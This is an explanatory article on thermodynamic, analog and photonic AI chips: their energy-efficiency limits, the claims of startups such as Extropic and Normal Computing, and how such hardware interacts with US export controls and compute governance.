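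Factories matter most for designs that need new materials, which Hooker expects to take 10 to 20 years to develop. A new factory cost about $7 billion in 2017. Most newcomers avoid that expense by designing for existing production lines. Extropic, for example, uses ordinary transistors. Earlier probabilistic chips relied on magnetic components that manufacturers had not yet integrated with transistors at commercial scale.

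AI companies have also committed large sums in advance. In November 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Some of that money will pay for buildings and power lines that could serve any kind of chip. Still, the deal is worth about 350 times the roughly $85 million that Normal Computing, a leading thermodynamic computing startup, has raised in total.

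### A moving target

A newcomer also has to beat the digital chips on sale when its product is ready. In 2024 the research institute Epoch AI estimated that leading AI chips were becoming about 40% more energy-efficient each year. Developing a chip takes two to three years, by Hooker's figures, and at that rate digital chips would become 2 to 2.7 times as efficient in the meantime. A design that started with a tenfold efficiency advantage would have a four- or fivefold advantage at launch.

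Much of the recent improvement comes from using shorter numbers. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes on the order of 256 single-bit operations, and multiplying two 4-bit numbers takes about 16. By Nvidia's specifications, the H100 performs 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule. The B200, announced two years later in 2024, performs about 2.25 trillion at 16 bits and 9 trillion at 4 bits. A developer who moved from 16-bit work on the H100 to 4-bit work on the B200 would get 6.4 times as many operations per joule, with a factor of 4 coming from shorter numbers and a factor of 1.6 from everything else.

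Digital chips' use of shorter numbers also takes away some of analog's advantage. The resources analog circuits need rise so steeply with precision that these circuits are most attractive for short numbers, which digital chips now handle efficiently and without converters. But digital designers can shorten numbers only a few more times, because 4 bits is already close to the minimum of one.

Better manufacturing adds less. In June 2026 IBM announced a method of stacking transistors. *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* (Lee, 2026) reported that the method was up to 70% more energy-efficient than IBM's 2021 technology and could reach the market in about five years. A 70% gain over five years is about 11% a year. The demonstration was also at an early stage, because the working circuit IBM described was an inverter, one of the simplest logic circuits.

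### The physical limits

Thermodynamics sets the lowest limit on the energy ordinary computing uses. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

No practical chip can run at that energy, because thermal noise would corrupt its data. The chance that noise pushes a bit over an energy barrier E is roughly e^(−E/kT), so a barrier of kT ln 2 fails half the time. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at about 1.8 billion cycles per second. If each transistor had one chance to fail per cycle, a barrier of 40 kT would allow about 600 errors a second, and 60 kT would allow about one every nine days. Reliability alone therefore raises the minimum energy nearly a hundredfold.

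*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that switching a logic gate in a real chip takes 10⁻¹⁶ joules or more, which is over 30,000 times Landauer's minimum. Charging the wires between transistors also takes energy. The charge a wire needs per unit length has barely changed in 15 years, so wires have used a growing share of the energy as transistors have shrunk. Lowering the voltage saves energy, which falls with the square of the voltage, but at very low voltages there is little difference between a transistor's on and off states.

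Ho and colleagues estimated the minimum energy of a 4-bit operation by adding these two costs:

E = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × voltage²)

Capacitance measures how much charge a wire needs at a given voltage. Each quantity has a range of plausible best values, such as 30 to 3,000 transistor switches per operation and 0.1 to 0.6 volts. With the middle value of every range, each operation switches about 300 transistors at 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules each, or 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules in total, and the wires use about the same amount.

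They then drew random values from the ranges many times to see how the total varied. The central estimate was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, which is 207 times the H100's efficiency if energy rises with the square of the number of bits. One standard deviation, a factor of about five, in either direction gives a range of roughly 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency.

At 40% a year, a 207-fold gain takes 16 years from the H100's release in 2022. Ho and colleagues cite a slower trend for GPUs, a doubling every 2.7 years, and at that rate it takes 21. Repeating the calculation with the B200 gives two different answers, depending on the length of the numbers:

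| Starting point | Improvement left | Years at 40% a year | Years at a doubling every 2.7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit (2022) | 207-fold | 16 | 21 |
| B200, 16-bit (2024) | about 130-fold | 14 | 19 |
| B200, 4-bit (2024) | about 520-fold | 19 | 24 |

The 4-bit figure leaves more room for improvement because the B200 gains only a factor of 4 from shorter numbers, whereas the square rule predicts 16. Much of the gap probably comes from moving data, because the energy that takes falls only in proportion to the number of bits. On these estimates, chips would reach the limit between about 2038 and 2048. At 40% improvement a year, a 1,000-fold limit would be reached only about ten years later than a 40-fold one. Progress would probably slow well before the limit, though, and the B200's 16-bit gain over the H100 was already closer to 26% a year than to 40%.

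The estimate is too optimistic for language models because its wire lengths cover the arithmetic units but not the distance to external memory. But it also excludes computing inside memory, optical links and reversible circuits that recover energy instead of releasing it as heat. Digital engineers could use any of these to exceed the estimate.

### Whether AI needs more efficient chips

*Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* argues that digital chips are about to reach physical limits in density, speed and power, and that meeting future demand will require other kinds of computing. Several of its contributors work for anabrid, which makes analog computers. The paper points out, for example, that clock speeds have hardly risen in two decades, because doubling the speed more than doubles the power. But AI performance rose sharply over the same period because GPUs do more calculations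 at once.

The opposing view is that developers can simply use more energy. Epoch AI's *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, a summary of the 2023 study, calculates that chips at the estimated efficiency limit, supplied with all the energy the world used in 2021, could do about ten billion times the computation that trained GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Even a thousandth of that energy, a steady 16 gigawatts for a year, would be enough for H100s running at peak efficiency to do tens of thousands of times GPT-4's training computation. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI concluded that training runs 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's would probably be feasible by 2030, with power and chip production as the tightest constraints.

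Electricity is also a small part of the cost. Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100 bought for $30,000 would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. A chip with the same price and speed that used no power would therefore save only about 9% of the combined cost of chip and electricity.

However, that calculation applies only where enough electricity is available. If a data centre cannot get a larger grid connection, chips that are twice as efficient let it do twice as much computing, which is worth much more than the saving on the bill. So efficiency matters to AI companies mostly where power is scarce, and there they can also build power stations or move to places with spare supply.

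### Computing with noise

Digital chips use extra energy to maintain noise margins against random fluctuations, and then use more to generate artificial randomness for programs that need it. A thermodynamic chip would use the fluctuations directly.

It does this by sampling from an energy function, which assigns an energy to every possible state of the machine. A state's probability is proportional to e^(−energy), so low-energy states are more likely. For example, if two units can each be +1 or −1, and the energy is −1 when they agree and +1 when they disagree, they will agree about 88% of the time. The hardware is an array of p-bits, circuits that flicker randomly between two states with odds set by an input voltage. Each p-bit adjusts its odds according to its neighbours, and after many rounds the array produces each state with the right probability. Training changes the connections between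 p-bits so that states resembling real data have low energy.

This is difficult with a complicated dataset because the energy function develops deep valleys, such as one for shirts and another for shoes, and the array gets stuck in one of them. To avoid this, Extropic chains together several simpler energy functions, each of which removes some noise from an image, as diffusion models do.

In the 2025 paper, Jelinčič and colleagues estimated that such a chip would use about 10,000 times less energy than a GPU to generate an image. The images were tiny pictures of clothing from the Fashion-MNIST dataset, reduced to pure black and white. Each image takes 8 denoising steps, and each step updates every p-bit in a 70×70 grid 250 times. At 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules per p-bit update, that is about 20 billionths of a joule per image. Extropic had built and measured only the random-bit circuit. The images came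 from a simulation on GPUs, and much of the energy estimate came from physical models.

The advantage was much smaller on a harder task. For the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, Extropic needed a conventional neural network to translate between images and p-bits. The combination matched a purely conventional model while using a neural network one-tenth the size, which cut total energy use roughly tenfold. Outside researchers also got poor images when they reran Extropic's method on the original greyscale Fashion-MNIST task with four denoising steps. *Generative Models on Analog Hardware with Dynamics* reports that the method scored 112.8 on a measure of the difference between generated and real images, where lower is better, compared with 80.8 for the researchers' own rival design.

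Extropic has since finished designing Z1, a chip with about 269,000 p-bits. The company expects it to use less than one watt and plans early access in 2027. *Thermalizing Stochastic Programs* (Amico, Jelinčič and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Extropic researchers, shows how to translate general random programs for Z1, but all its demonstrations ran in software. Extropic also signed a non-binding letter of intent with the US Commerce Department for up to $75 million, part of which would pay for demonstrating the chip's performance on generative AI benchmarks, according to Extropic (2026).

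Extropic has meanwhile moved towards mainstream AI. Its *Z1T* (2026) introduces language models similar to transformers and estimates a saving of more than 100 times over an H100, with conventional digital chips handling the operations that Z1 cannot. Z1 would average many random readings to produce the definite numbers that a transformer needs, which would cancel out much of the noise it was designed to exploit.

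Digital chips can also do probabilistic computing. *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* (Camsari, 2026) describes a machine made of linked reconfigurable digital chips that performs more than a trillion p-bit updates per second. Amico and colleagues' estimates imply a rate of 250 billion to 2.5 trillion for Z1. Any advantage for Z1 would therefore have to come from lower energy use, which Extropic has yet to demonstrate.

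Normal Computing works with quantities that vary continuously. A spring illustrates the principle. The stiffer it is, the less it jitters from heat. In suitable units, a spring of stiffness 4 has an average squared movement of 1/4, so measuring that movement gives the reciprocal of 4. A network of coupled circuits can invert a matrix in the same way. The company's first prototype, described in *Thermodynamic Computing System for AI Applications* (2023), was a circuit board for this kind of linear algebra and for drawing random samples.

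Normal Computing's first chip, CN101, passed an initial test in August 2025. The company advertises energy savings of up to 1,000 times on selected tasks. *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026), published by ARIA, the British government agency that funds the work, presents that figure as a target and gives no energy measurement from the test. ARIA says it is still unclear how far the approach can scale or whether it will work across different models.

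The theory is unfinished too. *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (Rolandi, Abiuso and colleagues, 2026), which has two co-authors from Normal Computing, describes the efficiency advantage as a hypothesis and begins to work out how much time and energy accuracy requires. *Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent* (2025) goes much further, estimating that a thermodynamic machine could recognise handwritten digits with about 10⁵ kT of energy, less than a ten-millionth of what a digital chip would use. Nobody has built that machine, and reading out its answer could use far more energy than the calculation. If converting each of its ten outputs to digital form took 2 picojoules, the advantage would fall to a factor of about 1,300.

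## Could unconventional hardware escape controls on AI chips?

Governments that want to limit who can build powerful AI mostly restrict chips, an approach called compute governance. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives four reasons why chips are easier to control than data, algorithms or trained models. Large clusters are hard to hide because they use so much power, with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100s drawing more than 25 megawatts. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published file. Officials can count chips and measure their speed. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most advanced chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces.

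A cheap, low-power chip from an ordinary factory would weaken most of these advantages. If analog chips cut power use by a factor of three to four, roughly the advantage of IBM's research chips over the H100, the 25-megawatt cluster would still need 6 to 8 megawatts. With the hundredfold saving that Mythic claims, it would need a quarter of a megawatt, about as much as a large supermarket.

Sastry and colleagues discuss new hardware only in a footnote. They expected neuromorphic chips to be useful mainly for running trained models and to depend on the silicon supply chain in the short term. They called optical computing mostly speculative, but that view is now out of date because Lightmatter has since run standard neural networks on a photonic processor. They mainly argue that better hardware would not remove the need for computing power. The richest developers can also buy efficient chips,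 so the most capable models would probably stay in a few hands. But any fixed level of capability would become cheaper to reach, which is a concern if that level is already dangerous.

### The controls in late 2026

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In December 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, extended them to more chipmaking equipment and to high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory beside AI processors. Under the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), applications to sell China chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, which has more memory than the earlier H100, now get case-by-case review instead of presumed refusal. The bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) makes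 clear that Chinese companies cannot avoid the licence requirement by buying through a foreign subsidiary.

The newest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires exporters to get a licence to supply overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The data-centre threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 H100s, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also removed a control on exporting model weights, which the government had never enforced.

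For now, smuggling ordinary chips is a much easier way around the controls than inventing a new kind of computer. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China, roughly a million H100s' worth. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that senators have proposed having the Commerce Department track AI chips.

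### What counts as an AI chip

Entry 3A090 of the US control list covers AI chips and measures them by total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-adds, in trillions per second. The factor of 2 is there because the multiplication and the addition are counted as separate operations, as they are in datasheets. The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication. Nvidia lists about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the H100, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. The H100 runs twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which are half as long, so its TPP stays the same.

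The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets the main threshold at 4,800. A TPP of 1,600 is enough if the chip also packs at least 5.92 units of TPP into each square millimetre, and a second tier covers somewhat less dense chips. The best-known analog and photonic processors fall far below 4,800, assuming that EnCharge's claimed peak refers to 8-bit numbers:

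| Processor | Trillion operations per second | Bit length | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 16 | 15,824 |
| EnCharge laptop chip | 200 | 8 | 1,600 |
| Lightmatter photonic processor | 65.5 | 16 | 1,048 |
| IBM 64-core analog chip | 63.1 | 8 | 505 |

The entry exempts chips with a TPP below 4,800 if their makers neither design nor market them for data centres. A hundred of EnCharge's laptop chips would have a combined TPP of 160,000, about the same as ten H100s, and would use about 800 watts, compared with 7,000 for the H100s. They would lack the fast links that let ten H100s work as one machine, but computing power could still spread through exempt products.

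Even a much faster analog chip might fall outside the entry, which applies to integrated circuits "having one or more digital processing units". A note lists neural processors and in-memory processors among its examples, but the entry does not mention analog or optical devices. On a plain reading, the entry therefore excludes purely analog chips but includes any chip with at least one digital unit, as most practical analog AI chips have. For these mixed chips, the formula adds up performance over all processing units, digital or otherwise. This reading is an inference from the wording, and the agency could interpret the entry differently.

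The rules are also looser for chips from older factories. The density test counts only the area of silicon with non-planar (three-dimensional) transistors, which manufacturers use at about 16 nanometres and below. A chip made at 28 nanometres normally has flat transistors, so the density test has no area to divide by and seems not to apply, leaving only the 4,800 threshold. Foundries must also presume that a large chip made at 16 nanometres or below is a controlled data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise, but this presumption doesn't apply at 28 nanometres.

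Two older entries cover part of the gap. Both come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about 40 countries coordinate export controls, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2018) revised them to match changes agreed there. Entry 3A001 includes "neural network integrated circuits" with no performance threshold. Taken literally, that wording would cover almost every AI chip, but the government wrote a new entry for GPUs in 2022, which suggests that officials had not read the old one so broadly.

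Entry 4A004 covers neural computers and optical computers. US regulations define a neural computer as a device that mimics neurons and whose hardware can change the strength and number of its connections in response to earlier data. Hinton's mortal computer fits this definition well, but a chip that only runs fixed weights fits poorly. An optical computer must represent data with light and use logic elements built from directly coupled optical devices, so photonic processors that convert the signal to electronic form after every multiplication may not qualify.

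### Measuring a machine that does not use digital numbers

Officials could add the words "analog" and "optical" to entry 3A090 fairly easily, but setting a threshold would be harder. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing control lists at least once a year, and the US government has revised its chip rules more often than that.

ACCEL, an image-recognition chip from Tsinghua University in Beijing, shows why TPP is hard to calculate for analog hardware. Its designers reported 4,600 trillion operations per second in *Nature* in 2023. Light passing through the chip's optical part did more than 99% of them. The brightness of a light beam has no bit length, so officials would have to assign one. At 1 bit per operation, the TPP would be 4,600, just below the threshold. At 8 bits it would be 36,800, more than twice that of an H100. However, ACCEL sorts images into a few classes and could not run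 a language model.

Officials could instead use effective precision, the number of levels a circuit can reliably distinguish (16 levels equal 4 bits). But noise, temperature and age all change that number, so the same chip could be above the threshold when new and below it a year later.

Spiking and probabilistic chips pose a different problem because the formula counts multiply-adds. A spiking chip mostly adds, and only when a spike arrives, so its theoretical peak can be far above its normal rate. In a probabilistic chip, p-bits change state, which is not a multiply-add.

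Limits on training have the same weakness. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are arithmetic steps on numbers in a standard digital format. An analog circuit that computes by letting a voltage settle performs no such operations. Regulators could instead count the operations a digital computer would need to do the same job, but the count would depend on how they defined the job. Multiplying by a matrix in one pass through a 256×256 crossbar would count as 65,536 multiply-adds, while simulating the currents in the same circuit over a thousand moments would take at least a thousand times as many. The European Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk based on its capabilities, regardless of how its developer trained it.

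### China's older production lines

The definition of an AI chip matters less for chips that China designs and makes itself, since no exporter needs a licence to supply them. Controls limit those chips by denying Chinese companies advanced equipment, memory and foreign manufacturing. Analog and photonic designs might avoid much of that, because they can use older factories, and China has many of them. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* includes such mature-node technology in its discussion of the controls and their potential gaps.

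The most prominent Chinese example is an analog system that Zhong Sun's group at Peking University described in *Nature Electronics* in October 2025. It solves matrix equations, which means finding the unknown inputs that produce a known output. One analog circuit gives a rough answer, a second calculates how far off it is, and the first then solves for the correction. Suppose the equation is 8x = 5.6, so the true answer is 0.7, but the rough circuit divides by 10 instead of 8. Its first answer is 0.56, and 8 × 0.56 falls 1.12 short of 5.6. Dividing that shortfall by 10 and adding the result to the first answer gives 0.672, and another round gives 0.694. Each round cuts the error fivefold. With this method, memory devices that each store only 3 bits reached 24-bit precision.

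The group projected a thousand times the throughput of leading digital processors and a hundred times their energy efficiency. A start-up built on the work says 28-nanometre and older processes are good enough for the chips. However, the demonstration inverted only 16×16 matrices, and its application was separating the signals that reach a wireless base station with many antennas. Language models mainly multiply matrices, and theirs have thousands of rows. Equation solving could help with some advanced training methods, but the group has not trained a large model with it.

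Older factories would also be of limited help with large models. IBM needed five analog chips to hold 45 million weights. At that density, one copy of a trillion-weight model would fill about 110,000 chips, and linking them would require a great deal of networking or advanced packaging. Storing weights inside the processor reduces the need for high-bandwidth memory, but a language model must also store intermediate results, which grow with every word. Most analog memories are too slow to rewrite and wear out too quickly to hold these results, so an analog system would probably still need conventional memory and a digital partner chip.

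Training is a bigger obstacle because engineers train the networks for nearly all these chips on digital hardware. A Chinese developer would therefore still need a large cluster of GPUs or domestic equivalents. If analog chips become practical, they are likely to weaken controls on running models well before controls on training them.

Regulators could also watch the factories, because a large programme would be hard to hide completely. But the concentration of chipmaking that Sastry and colleagues rely on exists mainly at 7 nanometres and below. Many more companies make 28-nanometre chips, which don't require ASML's most advanced machines, and their factories also make chips for cars and household appliances. Sastry and colleagues estimate that fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022 were data-centre AI chips. An inspector could easily find a 28-nanometre factory and still not know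 which of its chips were for AI. Unusual memory materials would narrow the search, since fewer factories handle them.

### Weights that nobody can copy

True mortal computation would also help regulators contain finished models. Sastry and colleagues argue that governments have to regulate training because a finished model is so hard to contain. Thieves can steal its weights, and each copy needs so little hardware that it can escape notice. If the weights worked on only one device, a stolen file would be useless, and nobody could quickly copy a dangerous model onto many machines. But anyone able to question the machine at length could still distil it into another.

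The same property would make machines harder to inspect. A developer can now test one model, expect every copy to behave the same way, and give outside testers their own copy. Testers of mortal hardware would have to visit the machine or query it remotely, and one device passing would not show that the next was safe. If one machine in a thousand had learned something dangerous, testing a hundred at random would have only a 10% chance of including it. A device that kept learning could also change after its test, and nobody could restore the earlier version for comparison.

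Verifying an international agreement would be harder too. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights during training. Inspectors could then rerun short stretches of training to check whether the developer had reported it honestly. On noisy analog hardware the rerun would not exactly match the original, so inspectors would have to decide how much difference to accept, and a developer could hide cheating within that margin.

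The analog chips now on the market are not mortal in this sense. They could be the worst case for a regulator, because they would be hard to count and would still run weights that anyone could copy.

Few international agreements deal with hardware research. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in 2024, concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law and sets no limits on chips. The strictest detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Its 2025 draft would cap the size of training runs, require monitoring of clusters larger than 16 H100s, and restrict research into more efficient AI chips and new AI methods. The wording seems broad enough to cover analog and photonic processors designed for AI, but to apply the monitoring threshold, inspectors would still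 have to decide how many H100s an analog machine is equivalent to.
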